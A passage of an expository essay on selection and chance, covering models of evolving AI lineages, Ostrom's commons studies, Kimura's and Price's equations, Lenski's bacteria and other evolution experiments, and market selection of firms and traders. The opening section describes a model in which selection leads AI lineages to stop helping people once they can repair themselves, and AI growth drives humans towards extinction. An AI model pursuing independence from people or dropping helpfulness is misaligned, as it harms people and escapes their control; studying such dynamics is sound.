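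In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose measuring instead how close a system is to evolving. Inspectors would check whether it can create new copies, whether changes to it persist, what produces those changes, what decides which versions survive, and what it can reach in the outside world. Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry. Checking these properties separately would make the argument over the Darwin Gödel Machine easier to settle, because a system can have some of them and lack others.

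### When helping people pays

Butler, the Victorian novelist, thought machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao examine that idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), using a model in which people no longer directly decide which AI systems multiply but can still choose which ones to help.

A lineage in the model is a set of AI copies that share a policy, such as one family of models. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping people or spends everything on making more copies. Helping therefore slows a lineage's growth. If the help lets people prosper and support more AI, every lineage benefits, including those that never helped, so this prosperity gives the helpful lineage no advantage.

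The advantage comes from failures. With probability *p*, a cycle brings a breakdown that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in shared software. People then restore helpful copies with probability *s* and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. The lineage may also be able to repair itself. Let *R* be its own capacity to recover divided by the capacity that people offer. If people give no other rewards, selection favours a lineage in which the share of copies that help is

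*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*R*/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The formula applies only if *s* is above one half, since people who help at random give no reason to be helpful. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second subtracts the human help that unhelpful copies get by mistake, and the third the lineage's ability to do without people.

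Suppose that 2% of cycles bring a breakdown, helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, people never make mistakes and the lineage cannot repair itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first breakdown, then disappears. If every copy helps, the lineage survives but leaves 10% fewer copies in each ordinary cycle. Over many cycles, a lineage grows fastest when 20% of its copies help, outgrowing the fully helpful one by about 5% a cycle.

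| Accuracy of targeting (*s*) | Own capacity to recover, relative to people's (*R*) | Copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 21% | 0 |

With these losses and risks, helpfulness disappears if people's targeting is less than about 85.5% accurate, even if the lineage depends on them completely. It also disappears once the lineage's own capacity reaches about 20% of people's, even if their targeting is perfect. But if targeting is perfect and each helpful copy receives a bonus in ordinary cycles worth at least 10% of its normal yield, the bonus makes up for what the copy loses by helping, and selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps.

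Either condition can fail. A lineage can put resources into its own backup systems, and once these protect it more than helping people does, selection favours dropping the help altogether. Growth alone can have the same effect, because if people can restore only a fixed amount, doubling the number of copies halves the help each one receives, which doubles *R*.

The targeting can disappear as well. Judging AI systems takes effort, but everyone enjoys the services it encourages. Lo and Zhao imagine that some people target their help and others help AI systems at random, and that children inherit their parents' habit. If both groups benefit equally, targeting only adds effort, so the habit dies out. If those who target keep part of the benefit, the habit can spread, but only if enough people already have it. In the example, with no self-repair, targeting would bring no benefit until about 71%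 of people did it perfectly, because below that level selection wouldn't favour any helpfulness.

Even if some helpfulness persists, it may be too little to save people. In the model, helpful copies raise the growth of the human population, unhelpful ones lower it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If a helpful copy does as much good as an unhelpful one does harm, and AI's influence can grow without limit, the human population will eventually shrink unless at least half the copies help. In the example above, with perfect targeting and a self-repair capacity one tenth of people's, selection keeps only 10% of copies helpful. If that lineage can also outgrow the human population unaided, people die out while some AI copies are still helping them. A lineage that cannot repair itself at all is less dangerous, because it depends on people to restore it and fewer of them remain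 as the population shrinks.

Chance can decide between these endings. Two simulations began from the same starting point, and in both, people's capacity to restore AI grew with their numbers. In one, five breakdowns in the first human generation held AI back long enough for the human population to grow, and AI's helpfulness increased with it. In the other, there was only one breakdown, so AI multiplied too quickly and the human population fell towards zero. People came out ahead within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 runs from that starting point. The outcome depends heavily on the timing of early accidents, even though selection operates throughout.

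Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody can estimate the quantities well. The insurance also works only if copies act independently, since some copies in a lineage could not protect the rest if they all did the same thing in each cycle. Direct control over copying does not remove the difficulty, because people who evaluate imperfectly may favour systems that only look helpful, and real helpfulness can fade once the control ends. The human side is probably the least realistic part, because the people in it inherit a habit of judging AI and cannot set up an inspectorate, change the law or pay someone to do the judging.

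### Groups that change the criterion themselves

Real communities have often done such things without a single ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that many people share. Their users face the same temptation as the fish farmers on Alexander's lake. Economists had commonly recommended either private ownership or government control, but Ostrom found communities that had managed their shared resources without either, some of them for centuries.

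In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade residents to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The rule kept households from expanding their herds by taking more of the common grass, and made herd size depend on how much hay a household could produce. The villagers still competed, but they had changed what made a household successful.

Fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, had fought over the best places to set their nets. After years of trial and error, they listed the usable sites and drew lots for them each September. Every boat then moved to the next site each day, so all the fishers had a turn at the good ones.

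Someone has to enforce rules like these, a problem that the people in Lo and Zhao's model fail to solve. Both communities gave someone a personal reason to do it. In Törbel, the official who fined villagers for sending too many cows kept half of each fine. In Alanya, a fisher whose turn it was at a good site had strong reason to be there and to object if someone else had taken it. On Alexander's lake, a selfish owner would spend at most $1 to report a polluter, but would spend up to $151 if the reward were half of a $300 fine.

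Ostrom identified eight features, or "design principles", that long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users answer to the users or are users themselves.
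5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, small groups handle local matters within bigger ones.

Ostrom had chosen some of the arrangements for study because they had lasted, so the features they shared might not explain why they lasted. She therefore examined failures too. At Mawelle, in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns using large nets from the beach. The rotation was fair, but it did not limit the number of nets, and officials under political pressure failed to enforce a legal limit. Families kept adding nets to gain more turns, until there were far more than the beach could profitably support. Fishers at Bodrum, in Turkey, could not keep out newcomers with large trawlers, and competition eliminated the profits of a once successful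 fishery.

These failures lacked several of the eight features, so luck is a less likely explanation for the successes. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found the link between these features and success well supported. The evidence comes mostly from communities whose members could watch each other and expected to deal with each other for years. It shows that competitors can change the criterion they compete under, but as Mawelle and Bodrum show, they easily lose that power when they cannot limit who joins or how much each person invests.

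## How strong selection must be to overcome chance and history

If Alchian was right, populations with the same criterion of success should change in the same direction every time. The sceptics expect luck and history to make some of them change differently. Biologists can test this by founding a dozen populations from one ancestor and keeping them in identical conditions for years. They also have a theory that predicts how often the populations should reach the same result, based on the strength of selection, the size of the population and how common the useful variant was at the start.

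### How drift competes with selection

Drift comes from luck in who leaves successors. Suppose that in a population of 1,000 animals, each with two copies of a gene, half of the copies are a variant with a 1% advantage. Selection raises the variant's share by about 0.25 percentage points in a generation, while chance typically moves it up or down by about 1.1 points. Chance therefore matters more over one generation, but selection pushes the same way every time, while the random moves partly cancel and grow only with the square root of time. After about 20 generations, selection has had the larger effect. With an advantage of 0.01%, this would take about 200,000 generations, but drift alone would usually eliminate one variant or the other within a few thousand.

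A new variant is more likely to be lost by chance because it starts as a single copy. If each copy leaves one successor on average, about 37% of copies leave none. A 1% advantage lowers that figure only to about 36%.

The chance that a new variant eventually replaces all the others, which biologists call fixation, has a short formula. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived it in a more general form than earlier geneticists had. In a population of *N* breeding individuals with two copies of each gene, a new variant with a small advantage *s* takes over with probability

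2*s* / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

As *s* approaches zero, this probability approaches 1/(2*N*), because each of the 2*N* copies is then equally likely to be the ancestor of all later copies.

| Population | Advantage | Chance of taking over | Chance with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | −0.01% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.00005% |

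In a population of a thousand, a variant with a 0.01% advantage is only slightly more likely to take over than it would be by chance, and an equally harmful variant takes over almost as often. In a population of a million, the same advantage makes the variant 400 times more likely to take over than chance alone would. Any one copy is still very unlikely to take over, but the larger population also produces a thousand times as many new variants, so slight improvements accumulate there much faster.

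Whether selection overcomes chance therefore depends on the advantage multiplied by the size of the population. Firms don't reproduce like animals, so the formula is only a rough guide to them, but a trade with thirty firms is a very small population by this standard. A practice slightly better than its rivals could easily vanish from such a trade by bad luck.

Even in a large population, a variant with an average advantage can fail to spread if conditions vary. Suppose a variant gains 10.1% on its rivals in one generation and loses 9.9% in the next. Its average advantage is 0.1%, but 1.101 × 0.901 is about 0.992, so it loses ground while it is rare. Kimura calculated that with random swings of this size, a variant that starts at 1% of a very large population takes over only about 3% of the time. With a steady advantage of 0.1%, it would almost certainly take over.

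### When imperfect copying cancels selection

Bad copying can also cancel selection, as it did when a better business method kept slipping back to the old one. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two influences:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is a trait, such as how often a seller exaggerates, *w* is the number of successors an individual leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual's successors and that individual. The first term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term is the average copying error, weighted by each individual's number of successors.

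Suppose half of the sellers in the sales firm exaggerate 10% of their claims and the other half exaggerate 20%, for an average of 15%. Each of the more cautious sellers trains one newcomer, each of the others trains three, and then all the old staff leave. If the newcomers copy their trainers exactly, the average rises to 17.5%. The first term is 2.5 points and the second is zero. If every newcomer instead exaggerates 2.5 points less than their trainer did, the second term is −2.5 and the average stays at 15%. If they exaggerate four points less, the average falls to 13.5%, even though the less cautious sellers still train three times as many people.

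Random errors that are too high as often as too low do less damage, because they average out and leave the gain of 2.5 points unchanged.

Price's equation is an identity that holds for any population, so it can't predict anything until someone has measured both of its terms. An investigator who knew only that exaggerators were getting ahead would have measured just the first term, and could get even the direction of change wrong.

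### The chance of the same result everywhere

Cities offer a natural repetition of the same pressure, since most are warmer, more polluted and more heavily paved than the land around them. MacPherson, Caizergues and colleagues (2026), in *Predictions From Evolutionary Theory for Urban Environments*, give a formula for the probability that a useful variant takes over separately in each of *c* cities:

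[(1 − e^(−*Nsp*)) / (1 − e^(−*Ns*))]^*c*

*N* is the effective size of each city's population, meaning the size of an idealised population that would drift at the same rate, and *p* is the variant's share at the start. The part inside the square brackets is the chance of success in one city. For a variant that starts at 10%, the formula gives these figures:

| Population size × advantage | One city | All five of five cities |
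|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 15% | 0.008% |
| 10 | 63% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 97% |

In the third row, the variant is more likely than not to succeed in any one city, but it would fail in at least one of the five about nine times out of ten. An observer can be reasonably sure of the same result everywhere only if selection is strong enough to make that result nearly certain in each city.

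A variant's starting share matters as much as the strength of selection. When the product of population size and selective advantage is 50, a variant that starts at 1% instead of 10% has only about a 0.9% chance of succeeding in all five cities. The product would have to be about 500 to bring that chance back to the 97% it had with a 10% start. These figures depend on how a model scales selection. Kimura's version has a factor of four in both exponents, so it gives the same probabilities at a quarter of the product.

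The formula assumes that the cities are independent and have the same population size, advantage and starting share, so it measures robustness to chance but not to different histories. It also follows only one variant, although a population may reach the same result by another route. MacPherson and colleagues describe both possibilities. White clover in many cities has changed its production of hydrogen cyanide in parallel, through existing variants of two genes with large effects. Killifish in several polluted waters evolved tolerance through different variants that affect the same signalling pathway.

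### Twelve populations of bacteria

The best-known test of evolution's repeatability began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same strain. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask every day, where it grows a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, on a small amount of glucose. They freeze a sample every 500 generations and can later revive it to compete against its descendants or to restart evolution from that point. The bacteria cannot exchange genes, and the flasks are identical, so any differences between the populations come from mutation and drift, and from selection acting on the resulting variation.

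The twelve populations changed in many of the same ways. Their growth in the flask improved quickly at first and then more slowly. The cells grew larger and resumed growth sooner after each transfer, and every population lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose. At least three genes acquired mutations in all twelve populations, while most genes acquired none in any. But the exact mutation within a gene nearly always differed between populations.

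The populations also diverged much more in abilities that gave no advantage in the flask. After 2,000 generations, the changes in their performance on two other sugars, maltose and lactose, varied a hundred times as much between populations as the changes on glucose did. Selection had kept performance on glucose within a narrow range, but performance on the other sugars depended on which mutations each population happened to get.

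The largest divergence came much later. The flasks contained about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present. No population used it for more than 30,000 generations. By generation 31,500, a few bacteria in one population could, though poorly. Their share rose to 19% and then fell to about 1%, probably because competing bacteria had become better at using glucose. A variant that used citrate better then spread, and the population grew several-fold.

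The ability to use citrate could have come from a very rare mutation that might have happened at any time, or from one that depended on earlier mutations in that population. Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by restarting the population from samples frozen at different dates. If the mutation was simply rare, samples from every date should be equally likely to produce citrate users, but if it depended on earlier mutations, later samples should be more likely to produce them.

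| Replay experiment | Cultures | New citrate users | Generation of the samples that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution in flasks for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 |
| Plates of citrate, kept for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 and 32,500 |
| More plates, kept for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 |

No sample from before generation 20,000 produced a citrate user. The largest of the three experiments gave the weakest evidence, since chance alone would produce a pattern that strong about 8% of the time. For the three experiments combined, the probability is below one in 10,000. Sequencing later showed that the decisive mutation had copied a dormant gene for a citrate transporter to a place where a neighbouring switch turned it on in the presence of oxygen.

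Earlier mutations made citrate use possible but not likely. Of the 30 flask populations restarted from generation 30,500 or later, only four evolved it again. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after thirty years citrate use had appeared in only one of the twelve original populations.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that with a different strain of *E. coli*, citrate use would probably have appeared in all twelve flasks. If they are right, citrate use evolves reliably in that strain but rarely in Lenski's, and the choice of strain in 1988 was part of the history that shaped the result. Nobody could have predicted that result from the contents of the flask alone.

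The new ability did not immediately eliminate the old type, because bacteria that couldn't use citrate competed better for glucose. When Blount and colleagues mixed the two types in different proportions, the mixtures moved towards the same balance, with about 1% of the older type, which suggests that selection was maintaining both. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) reports that the older type still died out after more than 10,000 generations alongside the citrate users.

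### The same traits by different genes

Other experiments also show that some results repeat across populations while others vary. Pigeons kill feather lice by preening, and lice that match the bird's plumage tend to survive longer. For *Genomics of Experimental Adaptive Radiation in the Cryptic Coloration of Feather Lice* (2025), Baldwin-Brown, Villa and colleagues kept lice on white, black and grey pigeons for four years, or about 60 louse generations, with four separate populations for each colour. Lice on white birds became lighter and lice on black birds became darker, relative to those on grey birds. Lice did not change colour significantly on pigeons fitted with bits that kept them from preening properly. The birds, feathers and handling were otherwise alike, so preening caused the colour changes.

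The researchers then looked for places in the genome that selection seemed to have changed. Of the 103 they found, only 23 appeared in two of the four populations on the same colour of bird, and none appeared in three or four. Part of the mismatch may be because chance can hide real effects in populations of a few dozen to a few hundred lice. But drift is also powerful in populations this small. As a rule of thumb, selection dominates drift when the advantage is greater than one divided by the effective population size. For an effective population of 100 lice, the threshold is 1%. If a 10% advantage from colour is spread equally across 20 genes, each gene contributes only 0.5%, so selection can reliably change the colour, but which genes change depends largely on chance.

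Stronger selection doesn't necessarily make genetic changes more predictable. In *Repeatability of evolution and genomic predictions of temperature adaptation in seed beetles*, Rêgo, Baur and colleagues (2025) took beetles from California, Brazil and Yemen that had lived in the laboratory at 29 °C for about 200 generations. They moved two lines from each place to 23 °C and two to 35 °C, twelve lines in all, and measured seven traits, including adult weight and number of offspring. To compare the lines, they represented each line's change as an arrow in a space with one dimension per trait. An angle of 0° between two arrows means the lines changed in the same direction, and 90° means their changes were unrelated.

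The average angle was 39° among the hot lines and 67° among the cold ones, and the hot lines also changed faster. This fits the idea that heat, which harms beetles more sharply than cold does, selects more strongly. The genes showed the opposite pattern, as selection appeared to have acted on the same 296 genes in all six cold lines but on only 51 in all six hot lines. Both numbers are far higher than expected by chance. Still, genetic data from one hot line predicted adaptation well in a line from the same place but poorly in lines from elsewhere.

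Changing the strength of selection can also change what it favours. In *Strength of selection potentiates distinct adaptive responses in an evolution experiment*, Phillips, Sandoval-Powers and colleagues (2026) grew 60 populations of sexually reproducing yeast for about 200 generations, twenty with no added alcohol, twenty with 6% and twenty with 10%. At the sites in the genome that responded to alcohol, the higher dose produced larger shifts. But the two doses also affected partly different biological pathways, so extrapolating from the mild treatment would have missed some of the response to the harsh one. The populations given no alcohol also kept adapting to life in the laboratory. Without these controls, the researchers could have mistaken some of that change for an effect of the alcohol.

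Species can also adapt by different routes. In *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026) grew 15 populations of fission yeast under the conditions of an earlier experiment with budding yeast, a distant relative. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. Contamination and pipetting errors ended five populations, and the other ten evolved for 10,000 generations. All ten became fitter, but they gained less than the budding yeast had, despite starting less fit. The genes that changed repeatedly were mostly different in the two species. In fission yeast, many of them help the cell cope with a shortage of oxygen, and several populations had altered how they process sugar. In budding yeast, the recurrent changes had involved mating and the production of adenine, a component of DNA.

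All ten populations became fitter, but this is weak evidence that evolution is predictable. Selection favours whatever grows faster in the flask, so almost any successful response to it will count as higher fitness. The louse experiment is a better test because it involves a more detailed prediction, which history can more easily upset: lice should become lighter on white birds and darker on black ones.

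Sometimes populations under the same selection do repeat the same genetic changes. Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixation*, used fruit flies that had spent hundreds of generations under selection to breed either early, on a 10-day cycle, or late, on a 28-day cycle. They switched ten populations from early to late and ten from late to early. Death rates at each age moved towards those of the long-established flies on the new cycle, and became statistically indistinguishable from them within about 51 generations in one direction and 143 in the other. The frequencies of gene variants also moved back, in much the same way in every replicate, and by the end no single site in the genome clearly separated the switched flies from the long-established ones.

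The flies could reverse their evolution because they had kept the necessary genetic variants. When the researchers sequenced one early-breeding population more deeply, they found rare variants at about 24,000 of some 214,000 relevant sites where ordinary sequencing had shown no variation. Arnold and colleagues think selection preserved these variants, because a gene that helps early in life can be harmful later. All the fly populations had much the same variants available, whereas each of Lenski's bacterial populations had to wait for new mutations.

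The outcome also depends on how many ways there are to adapt. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) describes eight populations of yeast that grew with very little sulphate. The yeast had one obvious way to get more, by altering the gene that brings sulphate into the cell. Of 16 individuals whose genomes were sequenced, 15 had extra copies of that gene and the other had mutations in it. By contrast, another team grew 115 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2 °C and found more than 1,000 different mutations, although most affected one of two pathways.

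*Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* (Jiang, Pennell and Sallan, 2026) explains this with simulations in which 50 genes could rise or fall in activity. A simple target is like the equation *x* + *y* = 10, which has many solutions. Adding the requirement *x* − *y* = 2 leaves only *x* = 6 and *y* = 4. Similarly, when a body part had to meet many requirements at once, separate lineages ended up with similar gene activity even if they had started far apart. This constraint weakened when the genes' effects could also evolve. The simulations suggest that complicated outcomes are not always the least repeatable, though a population still has to be able to reach them.

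### Gould and Conway Morris

The experiments address, on a small scale, a dispute about the whole history of life. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould, a co-author of the spandrels paper, discussed the Burgess Shale, a deposit of fossils about 500 million years old that contains many body plans that no longer exist. Gould saw no clear sign that the survivors had been better designed than those that died out. He argued that if "life's tape" were rewound to that time and played again, the result would be radically different. Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist whose work on those fossils the book describes, drew the opposite conclusion, that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited".

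Blount notes that the philosopher John Beatty distinguished two versions of Gould's claim. In the first, populations that start the same and live under the same conditions can still end up different. In the second, the outcome depends on what came before, so a different start would lead to a different outcome. Lenski's experiment tests the first version, and the beetles from three continents test the second. In both cases Gould was right about many details, and Conway Morris was right about the traits that selection acted on most directly.

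*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* gives a reason why earlier events should matter. Some mutations help only in combination, as the final citrate mutation did, so a population that lacks the earlier mutation does not benefit from the later one. If each mutation had the same effect on success regardless of the others, later changes would not depend on earlier ones.

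Conway Morris's main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Orgogozo cites a count of at least 49 animal lineages that have evolved light-detecting organs. In his 2010 paper *Evolution*, Conway Morris extends the case to microbes. Bacteria and archaea separately evolved a rotating motor for swimming, and both have members that live in extreme heat or very salty water.

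Lists like this show that some results recur, but not what proportion do, because they leave out the cases where a result did not recur. Orgogozo points out that biologists tend to pick striking examples and then look for a shared environment to explain them. Many animals that live on snow are white, seemingly for camouflage, but the tiny snow flea is dark.

Convergence can also be a product of shared history. On four Caribbean islands, *Anolis* lizards separately evolved similar sets of body types, each suited to a different part of the habitat. Day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean, where conditions seem much the same, evolved a different range of types. Blount suggests that a lineage's past can narrow its options until the same outcome becomes almost certain. That outcome would not extend to a lineage with a different past. Someone who had studied only the *Anolis* islands might attribute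 the convergence entirely to the environment.

Given enough time, evolution can reach the same outcome repeatedly, as Conway Morris argues. Certain bryozoans, small colonial sea animals, evolved a protective shield and a water-filled sac beneath it, both of which required spines first. These features took 22 million and 33 million years to appear after the spines did, but each then evolved several times. History affected when they evolved more than whether they did. Citrate use might look equally inevitable if Lenski's experiment could run for a million years.

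### Why long-run prediction is harder

Biologists often picture evolution as a climb over hilly ground, where height stands for success. Populations that start in different places will climb towards the same top if there is only one hill, but if there are several, each population may get stuck on the nearest one, like Alchian's grasshopper on its rock. Orgogozo warns that short-run convergence on a nearby peak doesn't show that populations will later reach the highest one.

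Drift sometimes carries a population through a harmful intermediate step to a beneficial combination of mutations. Suppose two mutations are useful together, but the first alone reduces fitness by 0.1%. By Kimura's formula, that first mutation spreads through an entire population of 1,000 about one-thirteenth as often as a neutral one would. In a population of 10,000, it practically never does. Drift can therefore take a small population through the harmful step when it cannot take a larger one, although a very large population may produce the second mutation before the first has died out. This makes the outcome less predictable in small populations, where selection is weakest.

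When conditions change, so do the traits that selection favors. If the change is slow and the population still has the variants it needs, it may adapt, as the flies did when their breeding cycle changed. A sudden change can favor a trait that had no value before. An asteroid impact probably killed the dinosaurs and opened the way for mammals, and someone studying how dinosaurs competed with one another would not have predicted that. Cities cause a milder version of this problem because they change quickly. MacPherson and colleagues calculate that if pollution doubled the mutation rate in a population of 10,000, genetic diversity would rise by only about 10% in the first 1,000 generations and would take about 50,000 generations to settle. A theory of where the population will eventually settle is therefore of little use for a city that is a few centuries old.

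Small uncertainties also compound when each step depends on the last. If each of ten successive changes has a 90% chance of going the same way in a replay, the whole sequence repeats only about 35% of the time. With a hundred changes, the chance is below 0.003%. This arithmetic supports Gould's view only if early differences are permanent. Where populations can reverse them, as the flies did when they recovered variants that seemed lost, they may diverge for a while and still reach the same outcome.

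Even in constant conditions, the end point of evolution can be much harder to predict than its direction. All twelve populations of Lenski's bacteria were still improving after 61,500 generations. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist in the late 1990s might have expected them to reach their best possible growth after a few thousand.

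## Whether markets remove the unprofitable and the mistaken

The market selection hypothesis claims that competition removes firms that do not maximise profit and traders who hold inaccurate beliefs. One complication is that a growing firm puts more goods on the market, which lowers their price and may make the firm's own method unprofitable. Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, got the same broth every day however fast they grew. Alchian and Friedman argued for versions of the hypothesis without mathematical models. Later economists built models to find out when it holds, and measured how much real firms differ.

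### Firms that grow from their own earnings

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, distinguish the claim that firms that do not maximise profit disappear from the claim that the economy ends up as efficient as if it had contained only profit maximisers from the start. In their basic model, each owner has one firm and cannot borrow or sell shares. Every period, the owner takes part of the firm's revenue for personal spending and uses the rest to buy inputs for goods sold one period later.

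In this model, firms that do not maximise profit tend to disappear. If two owners are equally patient and one's firm consistently earns a higher return, the other firm's share of capital shrinks towards zero, even if the firms are in different industries. But an impatient owner who reinvests little can lose to a patient owner whose firm is somewhat less profitable. And a firm that is the only maker of something people cannot do without survives however badly it is run, because the price rises as its output falls.

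The claim about efficiency fails because firms can maximise profit in every period and still never produce the mix of goods that buyers want. Suppose buyers want two goods in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and one profit-maximising firm makes mostly lefts while another makes mostly rights. If the first firm has grown too large, there are too many left shoes, their price collapses and the firm makes a loss. The other firm earns a large profit, reinvests it and is too large by the next period. These swings die out if buyers are willing enough to substitute one good for the other. In Blume and Easley's example, the swings continue forever if a 10% change in relative price alters the proportions people buy by less than about 4%.

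In a second example, which is worse for the hypothesis, four firms turn the same input into goods X and Y. Firms 1 and 2 together can produce more of both goods than firms 3 and 4 can, so an efficient economy would use only the first two. But when buyers change the proportions of X and Y they buy by only about 1% in response to a 10% change in relative price, the economy alternates between a shortage of X and a shortage of Y. The table shows how each firm's share of capital changes in this case.

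| Firm | Output per unit of input | When X is scarce | When Y is scarce | Over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 X and 0.1 Y | +101% | −51% | −1% |
| 2 | 0.05 X and 1 Y | −69% | +81% | −44% |
| 3 | 0.9 X and 0.15 Y | +82% | −45% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 X and 0.7 Y | −26% | +35% | 0 |

Firm 1 has the highest average growth rate of the four firms, but it alternately doubles in size and loses more than half, so it ends each cycle slightly smaller. Eventually only the two inefficient firms remain. If firms 1 and 2 merged, a single owner could move money between them before each shortage, and the merged firm would drive out the other two. Without a merger, even a newcomer with firm 1's method and a third of the industry's capital can lose all of that capital.

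Few real goods are tied together as rigidly as these, so the example shows what can happen, not what usually happens. It is still a serious problem for the view that survival proves efficiency, because the market here removes the better methods without any bad luck or bad management.

Bad luck can also remove firms that are run to maximise their value to their owners. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which profits are uncertain and owners choose how much to pay themselves. Owners who maximise the expected value of their payments keep only a limited reserve in the firm, and a run of losses eventually exhausts it. Firms that hold back more money are more likely to survive, though they are worth less to their owners.

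### Investors who keep bad firms alive

Capital markets supply the outside money that Friedman thought could keep an inefficient firm going, so whether such a firm survives depends on who the investors are. If they all forecast correctly, nobody funds an inefficient firm and it never opens. Blume and Easley point out that the market then reaches the right outcome immediately, without any selection.

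If some investors are mistaken, inefficient firms last as long as those investors keep their wealth. Blume and Easley give an example with two good firms and a wasteful one, which produces a fifth less than one of the good firms from the same input. One investor always puts 87.5% of their savings into the other good firm and the rest into the wasteful one. A second, better-informed investor avoids the wasteful firm but expects the prices that would prevail if everyone were well informed. The first investor's choices distort prices, so the second often backs the less profitable of the two good firms. Unless the second investor starts with more than about 99.9% of all wealth, the first is never driven out. The second investor's share ends up fluctuating between 38% and 71%, and the wasteful firm stays open.

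Blume and Easley chose the second investor's strategy to produce this result, and they say other strategies of the same kind let that investor take over from any starting point. An investor who could predict prices correctly whatever everyone else did would also win in examples like this. But such an investor would need to know other people's mistakes in detail, including when those mistakes were about to change, and Blume and Easley doubt that anyone like this exists.

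### Accuracy and patience

The hypothesis holds up better for traders in a complete market, where people can buy or sell a claim on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that if the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, survival in such a market depends only on traders' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Their attitude to risk makes no difference in the long run.

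Economists measure patience by a discount factor, the weight a person gives to the next period compared with this one. In Blume and Easley (2006), *The Market Organism*, each trader has a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − belief error

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses practically everything. A trader's belief error is the average of ln(true probability / believed probability), weighted by the true probabilities, and it is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct.

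Suppose two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin by buying claims that pay $1 on heads or $1 on tails. One correctly puts the chance of heads at 50%, and the other puts it at 60%. With the logarithmic preferences in Blume and Easley's example, each trader divides their money between the two claims in proportion to these beliefs. Heads multiplies the ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the accurate trader's by 1.2 (0.6/0.5), and tails multiplies it by 0.8 (0.4/0.5). One head and one tail together multiply the ratio by 0.96, an average loss of about 2% a round. If the traders start with equal wealth, the mistaken one typically has 1% as much as the accurate one after about 226 rounds.

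Smaller errors last much longer, because the cost of an error rises roughly with its square.

| Believed chance of heads | Loss per round | Rounds to fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | about 23,000 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | about 920 |
| 60% | 0.0204 | 226 |
| 70% | 0.0872 | 53 |

Chance also matters over these periods. After 226 rounds, the trader whose estimate is 60% still has about a 6% chance of being richer than the accurate trader.

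Now suppose the mistaken trader has a discount factor of 0.97 and the accurate trader 0.95. The mistaken trader's greater patience is worth ln(0.97/0.95), or about 0.0208 a round, slightly more than the error costs. The mistaken trader therefore prevails, but by only about 0.0004 a round. At that rate, the accurate trader takes about 10,900 rounds to fall to 1% of the mistaken trader's wealth, and even then luck puts the accurate trader ahead about 41% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.96, the mistaken trader would lose.

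When the traders are equally patient, the price of the claim on heads is the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If they start equally rich, the price starts at 55 cents and moves towards 50 as the accurate trader's share of the wealth grows. If the mistaken trader's share grows instead because that trader is more patient, the price moves towards 60 and stays wrong.

Selection can even make a correct price worse. Suppose the true probability of an event is 50%, and a trader who believes it is 60% holds a third of the money, while one who believes it is 45% holds the rest. Their errors cancel, so the price is 50 cents. But the 45% trader is closer to the truth and gradually wins all the money, which pulls the price down to 45 cents. If the traders instead believe 60% and 40%, their errors are equally costly, so neither disappears and the price keeps wandering between 40 and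 60 cents.

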